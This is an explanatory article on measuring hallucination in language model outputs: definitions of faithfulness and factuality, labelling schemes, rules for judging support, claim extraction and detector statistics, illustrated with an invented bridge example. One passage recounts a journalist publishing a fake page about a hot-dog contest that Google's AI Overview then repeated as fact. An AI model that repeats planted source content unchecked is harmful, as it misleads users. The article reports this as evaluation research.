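# Measuring hallucination claim by claim in language model outputs, and the limits of automatic detectors

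## What counts as a hallucination and what a detector does

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. The text tends to be fluent whether or not anything supports it, and researchers call the unsupported statements hallucinations. The term first referred to machine translations unrelated to the original sentence. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how researchers then applied it to summaries that add things to a document, to factual errors, and lately to software agents that try to click a button the web page does not have.

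All of these uses compare a statement with some evidence, but people often don't say what that evidence is. Liu and colleagues describe a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asked where Holmes lives. The model answers that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might mark this as a hallucination because it conflicts with the passage, while one who tests general knowledge might accept it because it is true. Neither is mistaken, because they are checking the answer against different evidence. A statement is therefore a hallucination only relative to some stated evidence. This evidence is usually called the reference, and it can be text supplied with the task or found by searching.

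A statement is supported if it follows from the reference, contradicted if it conflicts with the reference, and undetermined if it does neither. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers test hallucination detectors, uses the same three categories. "Unsupported" covers both contradicted and undetermined statements.

The following example is invented, and there is no such bridge. A model receives this source:

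> The Harlow Bridge, designed by Ada Marsh, opened in 1932. It is 410 metres long. It closed for repairs in 2019 and reopened in 2021.

Its answer to a question about the bridge is:

> The Harlow Bridge, designed by Ada Marsh, opened in 1932. At about 400 metres, it is the longest bridge in the county. It closed in 2019 after a collision and reopened two years later.

The source gives the designer, the opening year and the 2019 closure, and "two years later" follows by subtraction. "Longest" is undetermined because the source has no information about other bridges in the county. The collision is also undetermined, since the repairs may or may not have followed one. If the answer had put the opening in 1942, that would be a contradiction. The length is harder to classify, because "about 400 metres" follows from 410 only if the checker allows rounding.

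Published definitions differ on whether a claim counts as a hallucination when its truth is undetermined. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, count any stretch of a summary that the source document does not support, except paraphrases and anything a reader could infer. Liu and colleagues count only false claims, not unknown ones. They ask the evaluator to fix a reference world (what counts as true), a view (how much of that world the model had access to) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when two conflict). These determine a truth function *T*, which labels each claim *c* in the response to an input *x* as true, false or unknown. The response contains a hallucination if and only if *T*(*x*, *c*) = false for at least one claim.

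The bridge answer contains two hallucinations under the first definition and, if rounding is allowed, none under the second. The first, wider definition suits someone who needs every statement to be traceable to the source, as in a summary of a medical record. The second, narrower one suits someone looking for outright falsehoods. Both are workable, but a rate measured under one can't be used to estimate the rate under the other.

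### Faithfulness and factuality

Faithfulness means that a response agrees with the source the model was given, while factuality means that it agrees with the facts of the world. A response can have either one without the other.

Maynez and colleagues have a good case of a true statement that is absent from its source. A BBC article described how Zac Goldsmith won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary placed this in the "2016 London mayoral election". The year was right, but it appeared nowhere in the article, so the detail was factual and unfaithful. (The same summary also renamed the candidate "Zac Goldwin", which was neither.)

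People also add information that the source doesn't contain when they summarize. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators mark the unfaithful words in summaries of 500 BBC articles, including the one-sentence summaries written by the BBC's own journalists. In 76.9% of the journalists' summaries, all three annotators marked at least one word. Those summaries were the articles' introductions, and they often included background that the rest of the article left out. The researchers presumed them to be true. In contrast, over 90% of the hallucinations from even the best of the four machine systems were also factually wrong. Those systems are long obsolete, but the figure for the journalists still shows that a faithfulness score can be badly misleading when read as a measure of truth.

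In the reverse case, a statement is faithful to its source but false because the source is false. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, had a tip that a single web page could change what AI tools tell people. Germain explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he tested this with an article on a personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. The article described a fictitious championship in South Dakota and put Germain in first place. A day later Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary at the top of its search results, ranked Germain first and cited the victory, according to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times article that the Miami Herald carried in 2026.

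Accuracy and source support can also move in opposite directions. At the request of The New York Times, the startup Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews on 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers. It ran the test in late 2025 and again in early 2026, after Google had moved the feature from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share of answers that were correct rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of those correct answers that were not fully supported by their linked pages also rose, from 37% to 56%. According to Oumi, only 39% of the overviews in the later run were both correct and fully supported.

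The exact figures are uncertain for several reasons. Oumi judged correctness only on the answer to the question but judged support on every statement in the overview, so an overview with the right answer could be marked unsupported because of an incidental detail. It judged support with its own detector, and the hand check it describes covered a small sample, 25 overviews in the example it gives. It also had to assume which text Google's model had used. Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not resemble what people search for. Wrong answers in SimpleQA affect the correctness figure more than the support figure, because checking a statement against a linked page does not require an answer key. Google's objection about unrepresentative questions applies to both figures.

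Writers use "hallucination rate" for either property. OpenAI's 2025 paper *Why language models hallucinate* equates it with the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA, a measure of factuality. By that measure, gpt-5-thinking-mini hallucinated on 26% of questions and the older o4-mini on 75%, although they answered similar shares correctly, 22% and 24%. Most of the gap came from abstention, as the newer model gave no specific answer to 52% of the questions and the older one to 1%.

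Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, object to this usage. They reserve "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the model's input or its training data. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. After the 2024 Paris games, that answer is false but consistent with the training data, so they call it a failure of factuality rather than a hallucination. They draw this distinction partly because the remedies differ. A model that abstains when unsure will hallucinate less without knowing any more, whereas giving it documents to consult adds knowledge. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the same distinction and credits Augenstein and colleagues (2024) with the argument that judging factuality requires an outside authority, while judging hallucination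 requires only the evidence the model was supposed to use.

The distinction is sound, but it is hard to apply to training data because outsiders can seldom inspect it. Bang and colleagues assume that most advanced models have trained on Wikipedia, and build test questions from it. Their test looks much like a factuality check against Wikipedia. Stating which reference the outputs are checked against avoids most of this problem.

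### Responses, spans and claims

An evaluator also has to choose what to label. The largest unit is the response, the whole text that a model gives to one prompt. A span is a stretch of words within the response, such as "after a collision", marked to show where the problem is. A claim is one complete statement that a person could check by itself, such as "the Harlow Bridge closed because of a collision". The evaluator may have to reword the text to get a claim.

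A sentence is often too coarse a unit for measuring hallucination because it can mix supported and unsupported information. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, found such a mixture in 40% of the sentences in biographies by ChatGPT. They split each biography into short single facts instead and computed its factual precision, which is the share of those facts that Wikipedia supported.

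Developers publish hallucination rates for more than one unit of text. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) gives both the percentage of claims with a factual error and the percentage of responses with at least one. A response with one false claim counts the same as a response with ten in the second percentage, so the choice of unit can greatly change the score.

Readers are not always told which kind of rate a figure is. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the hallucination rate on the announcement page changed from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% in little more than a day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*). OpenAI attributed such changes to fixes and ordinary variation between test runs. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the accompanying technical document, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026),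 had "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. The document defines a response-level rate, based on whether the model makes any error at all, for conversations that users had already flagged as containing errors. It is unclear whether the 4.2% is related to that test.

### Kinds of detector

Human checking is slow, so most large measurements rely on a detector, meaning any automatic method that marks claims, spans or responses as hallucinated.

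A reference-based detector compares a claim with a reference. It may be a small classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another, or a judge model, which is a language model prompted to assess another model's output. OpenAI's August figures come from a judge model with web access, which can search for its own references.

A reference-free detector relies only on the model's uncertainty, its internal states, or its answers to the same question over several attempts. If a model gives the Harlow Bridge a different opening year each time, it is probably guessing. Belikova and Rykov caution that consistency is only an indirect sign of factual support. A model that has learned a wrong date, for example, may repeat it every time. Methods that read internal states also require access to them, which the makers of closed models do not give.

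A reasoning-based detector writes out its intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving a verdict. In the bridge example, it might write that 2021 is two years after 2019 and then mark "two years later" as supported. It can also be given the source, so many detectors are both reasoning-based and reference-based.

The older literature uses "reference" in a different sense, which can confuse newcomers. Maynez and colleagues call a comparison with the source document "reference-less" because "reference" in summarization research traditionally meant a human-written summary used for comparison. In the terms above, their method is reference-based.

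### Measuring the detector

Four statistics describe how often a detector makes mistakes. Suppose human annotators have labelled 100 claims and found 20 unsupported. A detector flags 25 of the 100 claims, including 15 of the 20 unsupported ones.

Precision is the share of flagged claims that are unsupported, here 15 out of 25, or 60%. (It differs from factual precision, which describes a response rather than a detector.) Recall is the share of unsupported claims that the detector flagged, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is 0.67 here. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low.

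Cohen's kappa measures how much two sets of labels agree beyond chance. The formula is κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if both parties labelled at random at their own usual rates. The detector and the annotators agree on 85 of the 100 claims, and chance alone would give 65, so kappa is 0.57. A detector that never flagged anything would agree with the annotators on 80 claims, but its kappa would be zero.

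### The order of work

To measure hallucination claim by claim, the evaluator first sets a rule for which text is the reference and what counts as support. For the bridge, the evaluator must decide whether "about 400 metres" counts as supported and whether undetermined claims count as failures. The evaluator then splits the response into claims, so that the 2019 closure and the collision, which share a sentence, can receive separate verdicts. The evaluator or a detector checks each claim against the reference, and a formula turns the verdicts into a score. Finally, to validate the verdicts, people label a sample of the same claims under the same rule without seeing the detector's verdicts, and the evaluator compares the two sets of labels.

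## Deciding whether a claim is supported

An evaluator needs a rule for support that different people would apply in the same way. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed that the annotator put "according to the source" in front of the claim and ask whether the result is accurate. If the source says the Harlow Bridge opened in 1932 but doesn't mention a collision, "According to the source, the Harlow Bridge opened in 1932" passes and "According to the source, the bridge closed after a collision" fails, even if there really was a collision.

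Rashkin and colleagues call this standard Attributable to Identified Sources. A claim *s* made at time *t* is attributable to a set of passages *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*". The time matters because "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" was false in 2010 and is true now. The definition doesn't set the level of confidence, so each evaluator must choose how strict to be. The generic hearer is an idealization, since real annotators differ in background and expertise. Rashkin and colleagues had five people judge each output and took the majority verdict.

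In one study, annotators first read the output without the source and decided whether they understood it, because someone who can see the source may accept an unclear output by using the source to fill its gaps. They then saw the source and judged whether it supported the output. In conversations, they also saw the earlier turns, so they could read "he was 25 years old" as a claim about Harrison's age when his first solo album came out.

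The written instructions require the source to support every part of the output, and a misleading phrase, missing context or a slightly changed detail is enough to fail it. Annotators could also ask, as a journalist might, whether the source's author would accept the output as an accurate account. They had to ignore whether the source was correct, so the test measures faithfulness to the source rather than factuality.

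### Sets of labels

A yes-or-no verdict is enough to compute a score, but it doesn't show what went wrong. Several groups have used more labels.

FActScore, Min and colleagues' measure of factual precision, treats support as nearly a yes-or-no question. Annotators marked each claim in a biography as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant. Irrelevant claims include those about the wrong person and those that only elaborate on an unsupported claim. For example, if a biography wrongly says a singer appeared in a television show, the claim that the program is a television show is irrelevant.

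Min and colleagues say irrelevant claims should be removed from the biography, but their published percentages can be reproduced only by keeping these claims in the total and counting them as unsupported. Dropping them would raise ChatGPT's score from 58% to about 65%. The score for PerplexityAI, a search-based system that often copied irrelevant search results, would rise from 71.5% to about 85%.

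*ANAH* (Ji, Gu and colleagues, 2024) gives each sentence of an answer one of four labels: no hallucination, contradictory, unverifiable or no fact. In an example answer about the mathematician Omar Khayyam, a sentence crediting him with work on the decimal system is unverifiable because the reference does not mention any. "I hope my reply is helpful" has no fact to check. A sentence about a book called "Treatise on the Circumference of a Circle" is contradictory because the reference lists "On the division of a quadrant of a circle". This last label is debatable, since according to the reference Khayyam's surviving works *include* the listed titles, and a further book would not conflict with that. The annotators seem to have read the title as a garbled version of the real one.

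Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, had annotators mark spans in nearly 18,000 responses that models wrote from supplied text or data. Each span either conflicts with the source or is baseless, meaning that the source gives no grounds for it, and each problem is either evident or subtle:

- **Evident conflict:** the source has most of the injured travelling by road, and the response has them airlifted.
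- **Subtle conflict:** a restaurant that is always crowded becomes a restaurant "in a crowded area".
- **Evident baseless information:** the source lists takeout, and the response adds delivery.
- **Subtle baseless information:** a recipe calls for onions, and the response makes them "cooked onions".

The border between evident and subtle baseless information is blurry. Another of their subtle examples is a happy hour "daily from 4 pm to 7 pm", based on a review that only praised the happy hour. The invented times look more like the fabricated details in their definition of evident baseless information.

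According to Belikova and Rykov, FactCheck-Bench labels whether a claim is worth checking and whether the evidence completely supports it, partially supports it, refutes it or is irrelevant to it. The claim "it closed in 2019 after a collision" is partially supported because the source confirms only the closure. Min and colleagues avoided a partial-support label because its definition can be subjective and lead to low agreement. Splitting the sentence into one claim about the closure and another about the collision removes most of the need for that label.

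The table applies the four sets to statements about the bridge, two of which are not in the original answer.

| Statement | FActScore | ANAH | RAGTruth | FactCheck-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "opened in 1942" | Not supported | Contradictory | Evident conflict | Refuted |
| "the longest bridge in the county" | Not supported | Unverifiable | Baseless information | Evidence irrelevant |
| "closed in 2019 after a collision" | Not supported | Unverifiable | Baseless information (last three words) | Partially supported |
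| "I hope this helps" | Irrelevant | No fact | No label | Not worth checking |

Researchers often merge such labels into two. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts a RAGTruth response as hallucinated if it contains a marked span of any type, and acknowledges that this discards type and severity. Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues (*Halluscoring 2026*, 2026) ran a competition on Arabic question answering with a hallucinated-or-not label, although one of their two datasets also marks the wrong words and explains each error. Two labels are enough to filter out bad responses or roughly compare systems.

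Merging contradictory and unverifiable sentences into one category can hide how common each error is. Ji and colleagues found that in English answers a model wrote without a reference, 24% of sentences were contradictory and 33% were unverifiable. Someone given only the merged rate of 57% can't tell how many sentences were contradictory. The two errors also need different repairs. The annotators corrected a contradiction by replacing Khayyam's wrong book title with the right one, but they could only delete the unverifiable words about the decimal system.

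Finer labels are harder to apply, however. GPT-4's agreement with the human annotators was 90% for "no hallucination", 76% for "unverifiable" and only 29% for "no fact". Recording the finer labels is usually still worthwhile, because an evaluator can merge them later but can't recover them from coarse ones.

The wording of each label also needs care, particularly when a judge model applies it. The judging prompt in *ANAH-v2* (2024) reserves "no hallucination" for answers that are "completely consistent with the reference points" and introduce nothing contradictory, and "unverifiable" for answers with information that the reference points do not mention. If a source has no information about other bridges, "the longest bridge in the county" arguably fits both labels, because the source neither mentions nor contradicts it. "Follows from the reference" would be a safer test than "consistent with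 the reference".

### Rounding and arithmetic

The source gives the bridge's length as 410 metres, and the answer gives it as about 400. Rashkin and colleagues have no explicit rule for rounding. Requiring exact figures makes verdicts easy to reproduce, and it suits drug doses or load limits, where small differences can do harm. But people often round numbers when they summarize, and few readers would feel misled by "about 400". An evaluator could instead allow a margin of, say, 5%, which would accept this claim because its error is 2.4%. The evaluator should state the margin, or each annotator will choose a different one.

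A supported claim can be less precise than its source, but not more precise. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, the source gives 1904 as the year the New York subway opened, so a response that says "late 1904" is unsupported.

Their standard does allow arithmetic. Harrison's date of birth and the album's release month give an age of 25, which is hard to dispute. The argument for accepting only what the source states outright is that calculations can contain hidden assumptions. In another of their examples, the running times of three films add up to 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. To accept that total, an annotator has to know that these films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are for the theatrical versions.

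"Two years later" also involves an assumption, because a bridge that closed in December 2019 and reopened in January 2021 was shut for little more than a year. Most readers would take the phrase to mean the difference between the two calendar years, which the source supports. "Closed for 24 months" would be more precise than the source supports. A workable rule is to accept a calculation if the source contains all the inputs and the result is no more precise than they are.

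### When the source is silent

An added detail such as "the longest bridge in the county" may well be true even if the source doesn't mention it. Niu and colleagues still count such additions as hallucinations, because models often get detailed facts wrong and their knowledge may be out of date. They also tag these spans as possibly true so that others can apply a different rule. The tag covers 13.5% of all marked spans but 29% of those in question answering, so the choice of rule matters most there. Accepting true additions avoids penalizing informative responses, but someone then has to check the additions against another reference, and the result no longer measures only faithfulness to the source.

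A source can support a superlative if it covers all the candidates. Rashkin and colleagues accept the claim that Albanians are the largest ethnic group in the town of Gjilan, because the reader can compare the figures in a census table. A table giving the length of every bridge in the county could likewise support a claim that one of them is the longest.

An annotator may sometimes treat the absence of a claim from a source as evidence against it. PerplexityAI listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the films of the actress Julia Faye, but neither Faye's Wikipedia page nor the film's page mentions the other. Min and colleagues classed this as a contradiction because Wikipedia should have mentioned the role if it were real. Seven of the 30 unsupported PerplexityAI claims they examined were of this kind. The inference depends on how complete the reference is. When Min and colleagues searched the wider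 web for 30 unsupported ChatGPT claims about little-known people, they found support for three. A source as short as the one about the bridge is far too incomplete for this inference.

Blank fields in a database raise the same problem. Niu and colleagues had models describe restaurants and bars from structured records in which some fields were empty. The models sometimes treated an empty field as a "no", and the annotators marked this as baseless because the true value was unknown. This rule accounts for 209 of GPT-4's 354 marked spans on the task, but only 69 of GPT-3.5's 384. The two models have similar totals under this rule, but without it GPT-4 has 145 marked spans and GPT-3.5 has 315.

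The collision adds a cause, not just a detail. Rust or ordinary wear would also explain the repairs, but a lenient annotator might still accept the collision, reasoning that repairs suggest damage and that collisions damage bridges. People do read this way, and a ban on all inference would fail many good paraphrases. Niu and colleagues are inconsistent about inference, since their definition of subtle baseless information includes "inferred details" while their prompt for detectors exempts anything inferred from the source. One way to reconcile the two is to accept an inference only if the source leaves no reasonable alternative. This rule would accept "The bridge closed because it needed repairs" but reject "after a collision".

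Common knowledge is harder to rule out. Suppose the answer had added that 1932 fell between the two world wars. Almost any annotator would know this, but the source does not mention the wars, so under a strict rule the addition is unsupported. Rashkin and colleagues report a similar case in which annotators failed a response for dating the musical *Carousel* to 1945, because the passage named the musical but not the year. A strict rule avoids arguments about what counts as common knowledge, which varies between countries and professions.

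Annotators can't exclude background knowledge completely, though. Even the claim about Harrison's age requires them to know that musicians release albums. A sensible compromise is to allow knowledge that helps the annotator understand the source, but not knowledge that adds a new fact. Another option is a separate label for harmless additions, like the "benign" class in the FaithBench benchmark.

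### Hedges and opinions

Suppose the answer had claimed that the bridge "may have closed after a collision". An evaluator could remove the hedge and check whether the bridge closed after a collision. This stops a model from passing the check by adding "may" to every guess. But when the source is itself uncertain, a response that faithfully repeats the uncertainty would fail.

Keeping the hedge avoids that error, but almost anything *may* have happened, so a careless annotator could mark every hedged claim as supported. The attribution test helps prevent this, although Rashkin and colleagues do not explicitly discuss hedges. "According to the source, the bridge may have closed after a collision" is inaccurate because the source does not mention that possibility. Since the hedged guess still fails, an evaluator who wants to credit models for expressing uncertainty should count hedged failures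 separately.

An evaluator can leave opinions out of the count, mark them as unsupported, or check them as reports of what somebody thinks. The argument for leaving them out is that no source can settle whether a bridge is handsome. But a reader may assume that an opinion in a sourced answer comes from the source. Rashkin and colleagues are stricter and fail a response that calls Louis XIV "a very good person".

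An opinion can be checked as a report of what someone said if the source contains it. PerplexityAI copied from Wikipedia a journalist's prediction that the actor Chadwick Boseman's achievements would prove heroic, but presented it as fact. Wikipedia supports only the claim that the journalist wrote this. Min and colleagues counted the sentence as unsupported, but it would have passed the attribution test if the response had named the journalist. According to Belikova and Rykov, TofuEval, a benchmark of dialogue summaries, has a separate category for opinions stated as fact.

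### The assumptions behind FActScore

Min and colleagues list three assumptions behind FActScore: that support is undebatable, that every claim is equally important, and that pieces of information in the reference do not conflict or overlap. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these meet the assumptions reasonably well. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) restates the assumptions for a version that runs on open models.

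It is usually clear whether a claim in a biography is supported. Pairs of annotators gave the same label to about 91% of claims. Min and colleagues attributed about 70% of the disagreements to claims that were debatable, which implies that at least about 6% of all the claims were. The true share is probably higher, since two people can happen to agree on a debatable claim. One disputed claim was that Gerhard Fischer was an inventor. The title of his Wikipedia page includes the word "inventor", but the metal detector already existed when he commercialized it. Min and colleagues caution that the score does not apply to nuanced or open-ended subjects, where such cases would be more common.

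They adopt equal weights from earlier work and do not test them. The bridge answer makes about seven claims, of which five are supported if rounding is allowed, so it scores 71%. To an engineer, the supposed collision might matter three times as much as any other claim. With that weight, the score falls to 5/9, or 56%. A tourist might care more about the length. With equal weights, nobody has to agree on such numbers and the score is easy to recompute, but a serious error can be hidden among trivial facts. RAGTruth's distinction between evident and subtle errors does not solve this, because it mostly reflects how obvious an error is rather than how much it matters to the reader.

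Even Wikipedia sometimes contradicts itself, so the assumption that the reference is consistent can fail. One passage dated Tim Fischer's term as Australia's ambassador to the Holy See from 2009 to 2012, while another gave 2008 to 2012. PerplexityAI also repeated a Wikipedia sentence that credited Sajid Nadiadwala with several awards for the film *Kick*, although a table listed only one. Min and colleagues treated the sentence as wrong and the claim as unsupported. The attribution test considers only what the source contains, so judging which passage is true goes beyond it.

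When sources conflict, the simplest policy is to accept a claim if any passage supports it. This is reasonable for a small, trusted collection but risky on the open web, where a single page about an invented hot dog championship misled Google's AI Overview. Ranking the sources in advance gives a definite verdict, but the evaluator has to justify the ranking. Excluding disputed claims avoids having to choose between sources, though it may remove the hardest claims from the test.

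Sources also go out of date. If the Harlow Bridge closed again last month, a source written in 2022 would still support "it reopened in 2021", but it could not show that the bridge is open today. Checking against a dated copy of the source makes the result reproducible and doesn't penalize a model for later events. Current information is more useful to someone planning a journey, but the same response can then pass one month and fail the next. Min and colleagues used a copy of English Wikipedia from April 2023 for their automatic checks, close to when their annotators finished.

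## Splitting a response into claims

Splitting a response into claims takes three operations. Selection picks out the checkable content, decomposition divides it into single claims, and decontextualization rewrites each claim to make sense on its own. Large measurements use an extractor, usually a language model with written instructions, to do this work.

In the bridge answer, selection removes nothing, because every part of the answer states something checkable. It would have removed a closing line such as "I hope this helps". Decomposition separates the designer from the opening year, the length from the superlative, and the 2019 closure from the collision. This leaves fragments such as "it is the longest bridge in the county" and "reopened two years later". Decontextualization replaces "it" with the name of the bridge and states which event the two years follow. The result is seven claims:

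1. Ada Marsh designed the Harlow Bridge.
2. The Harlow Bridge opened in 1932.
3. The Harlow Bridge is about 400 metres long.
4. The Harlow Bridge is the longest bridge in its county.
5. The Harlow Bridge closed in 2019.
6. The Harlow Bridge's 2019 closure followed a collision.
7. The Harlow Bridge reopened two years after its 2019 closure.

Decontextualization can conflict with decomposition because it restores context that decomposition removes. Claims 6 and 7 have to mention the closure to make sense, even though claim 5 already states it. If the source had dated the closure to 2018, a wrong year repeated in all three claims could make them all fail. Leaving the year out of claims 6 and 7 avoids this, as long as the bridge has closed only once.

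An extractor might also rewrite claim 7 as "The Harlow Bridge reopened in 2021". This version is easier to check, but the extractor has to calculate the year, and the evaluator would count any mistake in that calculation as an error in the response.

### How finely to divide

FActScore divides a text into atomic facts, which Min and colleagues define as short sentences that each convey one piece of information. ChatGPT's biographies averaged about 35 atomic facts in eight sentences. InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, drafted the splits, and human annotators revised them.

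It is hard to say where to stop splitting. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which splits into one claim for each state. One could also extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". They leave atomicity out of their criteria for a good split for this reason, and because finer splits had not consistently improved fact-checking in earlier studies.

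The extraction prompt in *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) splits text less finely. It instructs the model to list several objects of the same verb in one fact, and two subjects of one verb would presumably stay together too. If the source confirms only the Californian ban, the response scores 0 out of 1 when both states are in one claim and 1 out of 2 when each state has its own claim.

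Some statements lose their meaning when split into smaller claims. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of a sentence claiming that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. Its method extracts descriptions of a single event or state, together with the modifiers that identify it, such as time and place. Under this rule, "The Harlow Bridge closed in 2019 after a collision" could stay a single claim. The bridge answer would then have six claims, four supported, and would score 67% instead of 71%.

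The drawback is that one wrong modifier makes the whole claim count as wrong. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) stores a core statement and its modifiers separately. In the bridge example, the core is that the bridge closed, and the modifiers are "in 2019" and "after a collision". The checker sees all three parts together but marks each one separately, so if only the collision is wrong, the claim earns two points out of three. On 157 ChatGPT biographies that people had already labelled, scoring the parts separately reduced the average error modestly, from 9.2 to 8.2 percentage points, with the largest Qwen model tested. Liu et al. acknowledge that biographies may suit their method particularly well.

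### Selecting what is checkable

FActScore splits a response into claims without first selecting what to check. SAFE, a later method by Wei and colleagues, reuses most of FActScore's extraction prompt and also has no selection step, although it discards irrelevant claims after extraction. SAFE checks claims with Google Search, but Song and colleagues found it extracting claims that no search could confirm or refute, such as "I am 1000% better" and "My grandpa assembled a TV".

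VeriScore skips advice, fiction and opinions. It found about two claims per sentence in biographies but only three per hundred sentences in creative stories, which suggests that the filter works. Three raters compared its claim lists with SAFE's on 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of their judgments. However, the setup favoured VeriScore, because the raters had to choose the list with the least uncheckable content and Song and colleagues left out SAFE's relevance check to save money. VeriScore remains in use. It is the primary measure in *Only Say What You Know* (2026), with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

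Metropolitansky and Larson's extractor, Claimify, works through a response sentence by sentence. A language model first removes anything that can't be verified, so "the handsome Harlow Bridge opened in 1932" would lose "handsome". The model then checks for ambiguity. In one of their examples, John stresses how executives had supported him, "highlighting the importance of mentorship", which could be John's own point or the writer's interpretation. If readers would probably disagree about the meaning even with the context, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. Otherwise it splits the clarified sentence into claims.

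Discarding ambiguous sentences avoids penalizing a response for claims it didn't make. But discarded sentences can't lower the score, so a model that writes vaguely may look more accurate than it is. Evaluators who discard sentences should report how many they removed.

### Supplying the context

VeriScore's extractor reads each sentence along with the user's question, up to three sentences before it, and one after it. That context is usually enough to replace a pronoun with a name. Claimify also uses the question and nearby sentences, but it puts any context it infers in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so a human reviewer can see which words it added.

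How much context a claim needs is partly a matter of judgment. Metropolitansky and Larson propose a test based on whether added context changes the verdict. The evaluator writes a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, searches for evidence on both versions, and compares the results. For example, a podcast guest named John Smith may support government regulation of electric vehicles, but the extractor writes only "John Smith supports government regulations". If a search finds that Smith opposes regulation of health care, the checker may reject the claim. If the fuller version is then accepted, the missing context changed the verdict. In a claim about the decision that halted the 2000 Florida recount, "the court" needs no added context because only one court fits the description.

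Each detail added to a claim can itself be wrong, so adding everything is not a good solution. Gunjal and Durrett (2024) propose "molecular facts" as a compromise: claims that should stand alone but contain as little extra information as possible. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) describes the procedure as two prompts. The first lists the ambiguities in a claim, such as a name that several people share, and the second rewrites the claim to resolve them.

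Wanner and colleagues use an invented biography to show what can still go wrong. It calls Quentin Tarantino one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. Splitting this description without adding context gives "He was a director", "He worked in 1930s cinema" and "He was highly influential in the field of directing". Two of these claims are true of Tarantino. If context is added, all three mention the 1930s and are false.

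The DnDScore method keeps both versions, giving the checker "He was a director" as the claim to judge and the longer version as background. In one case, the extractor had added a different man's legal name to a claim about the wrestler Fuerza Guerrera. The checker rejected the expanded claim, but with DnDScore it correctly accepted that Guerrera "began his wrestling career". Separating the claim from the background is sensible, but it requires a checker that can tell them apart.

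Extractors that read one sentence at a time also can't detect when a later sentence repeats an earlier one, and they miss claims that span several sentences. In *FaStfact*, Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) judged that 39 of the 57 claims SAFE extracted from one response were faulty, many of them repetitions. Their method, also called FaStfact, extracts claims from larger chunks, up to the whole response. This also saves money, since a 30-sentence response split into chunks of ten sentences needs three model calls instead of thirty.

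The FaStfact paper compared the extractors with human annotations of 400 responses. FaStfact's claim count differed from the human count by an average of 3.4 per response, compared with 7.3 for VeriScore and 14.3 for SAFE. Chunks of 28 sentences or more gave counts closest to the human ones. These results support using longer chunks, but matching the number of claims is weaker evidence than matching the claims themselves. The annotators also seem to have edited FaStfact's lists of claims rather than writing their own, which would favour FaStfact.

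FaStfact's extractor can also give a verdict on a claim from the model's memory when it is confident. An evaluator measuring faithfulness should turn this feature off, because a verdict from memory does not check the claim against the source.

### Testing a split

People can test a split before checking the claims against a reference. *FactLens* (Mitra, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes several criteria for this. Four of them matter most for the accuracy of the measurement, including "fabrication" and "coverage".

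| Test | Requirement | A failure on the bridge answer |
|---|---|---|
| Atomicity | Each claim states one thing | "The Harlow Bridge closed in 2019 after a collision" |
| Soundness | Every claim follows from the response | "The Harlow Bridge is 410 metres long" |
| Completeness | The claims cover everything checkable in the response | A list without the collision |
| Sufficiency | Each claim is clear by itself | "It reopened two years later" |

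Soundness here depends on whether the response contains the claim, not on whether the source supports it. The figure of 410 metres is correct, but it wasn't in the response. Language models sometimes correct an error while extracting it, and the response is then scored on a claim it didn't contain. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses an extraction prompt that instructs the model to copy claims exactly as written, even if they seem implausible or contradictory. This guards against silent corrections but leaves less room to add context.

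Incompleteness can distort the score just as badly. If the extractor overlooks the collision, the bridge answer scores 5 out of 6, or 83%.

Mitra and colleagues had language models split 733 complex claims and people correct the results. When GPT-4o mini checked the pieces, its verdicts were more accurate for splits that did well on the four tests. This doesn't establish that better splitting caused the higher accuracy, because a convoluted claim may be hard both to split and to check. Repetition made little difference, but only because they counted a claim as false if any piece was false, however often that piece appeared. Repetition matters more when the score is a percentage.

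Automating these tests is difficult. On a set of deliberately flawed splits, a language model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.40 for atomicity and 0.43 for completeness, but at only 0.14 for sufficiency. People should therefore check sufficiency on at least a sample of splits.

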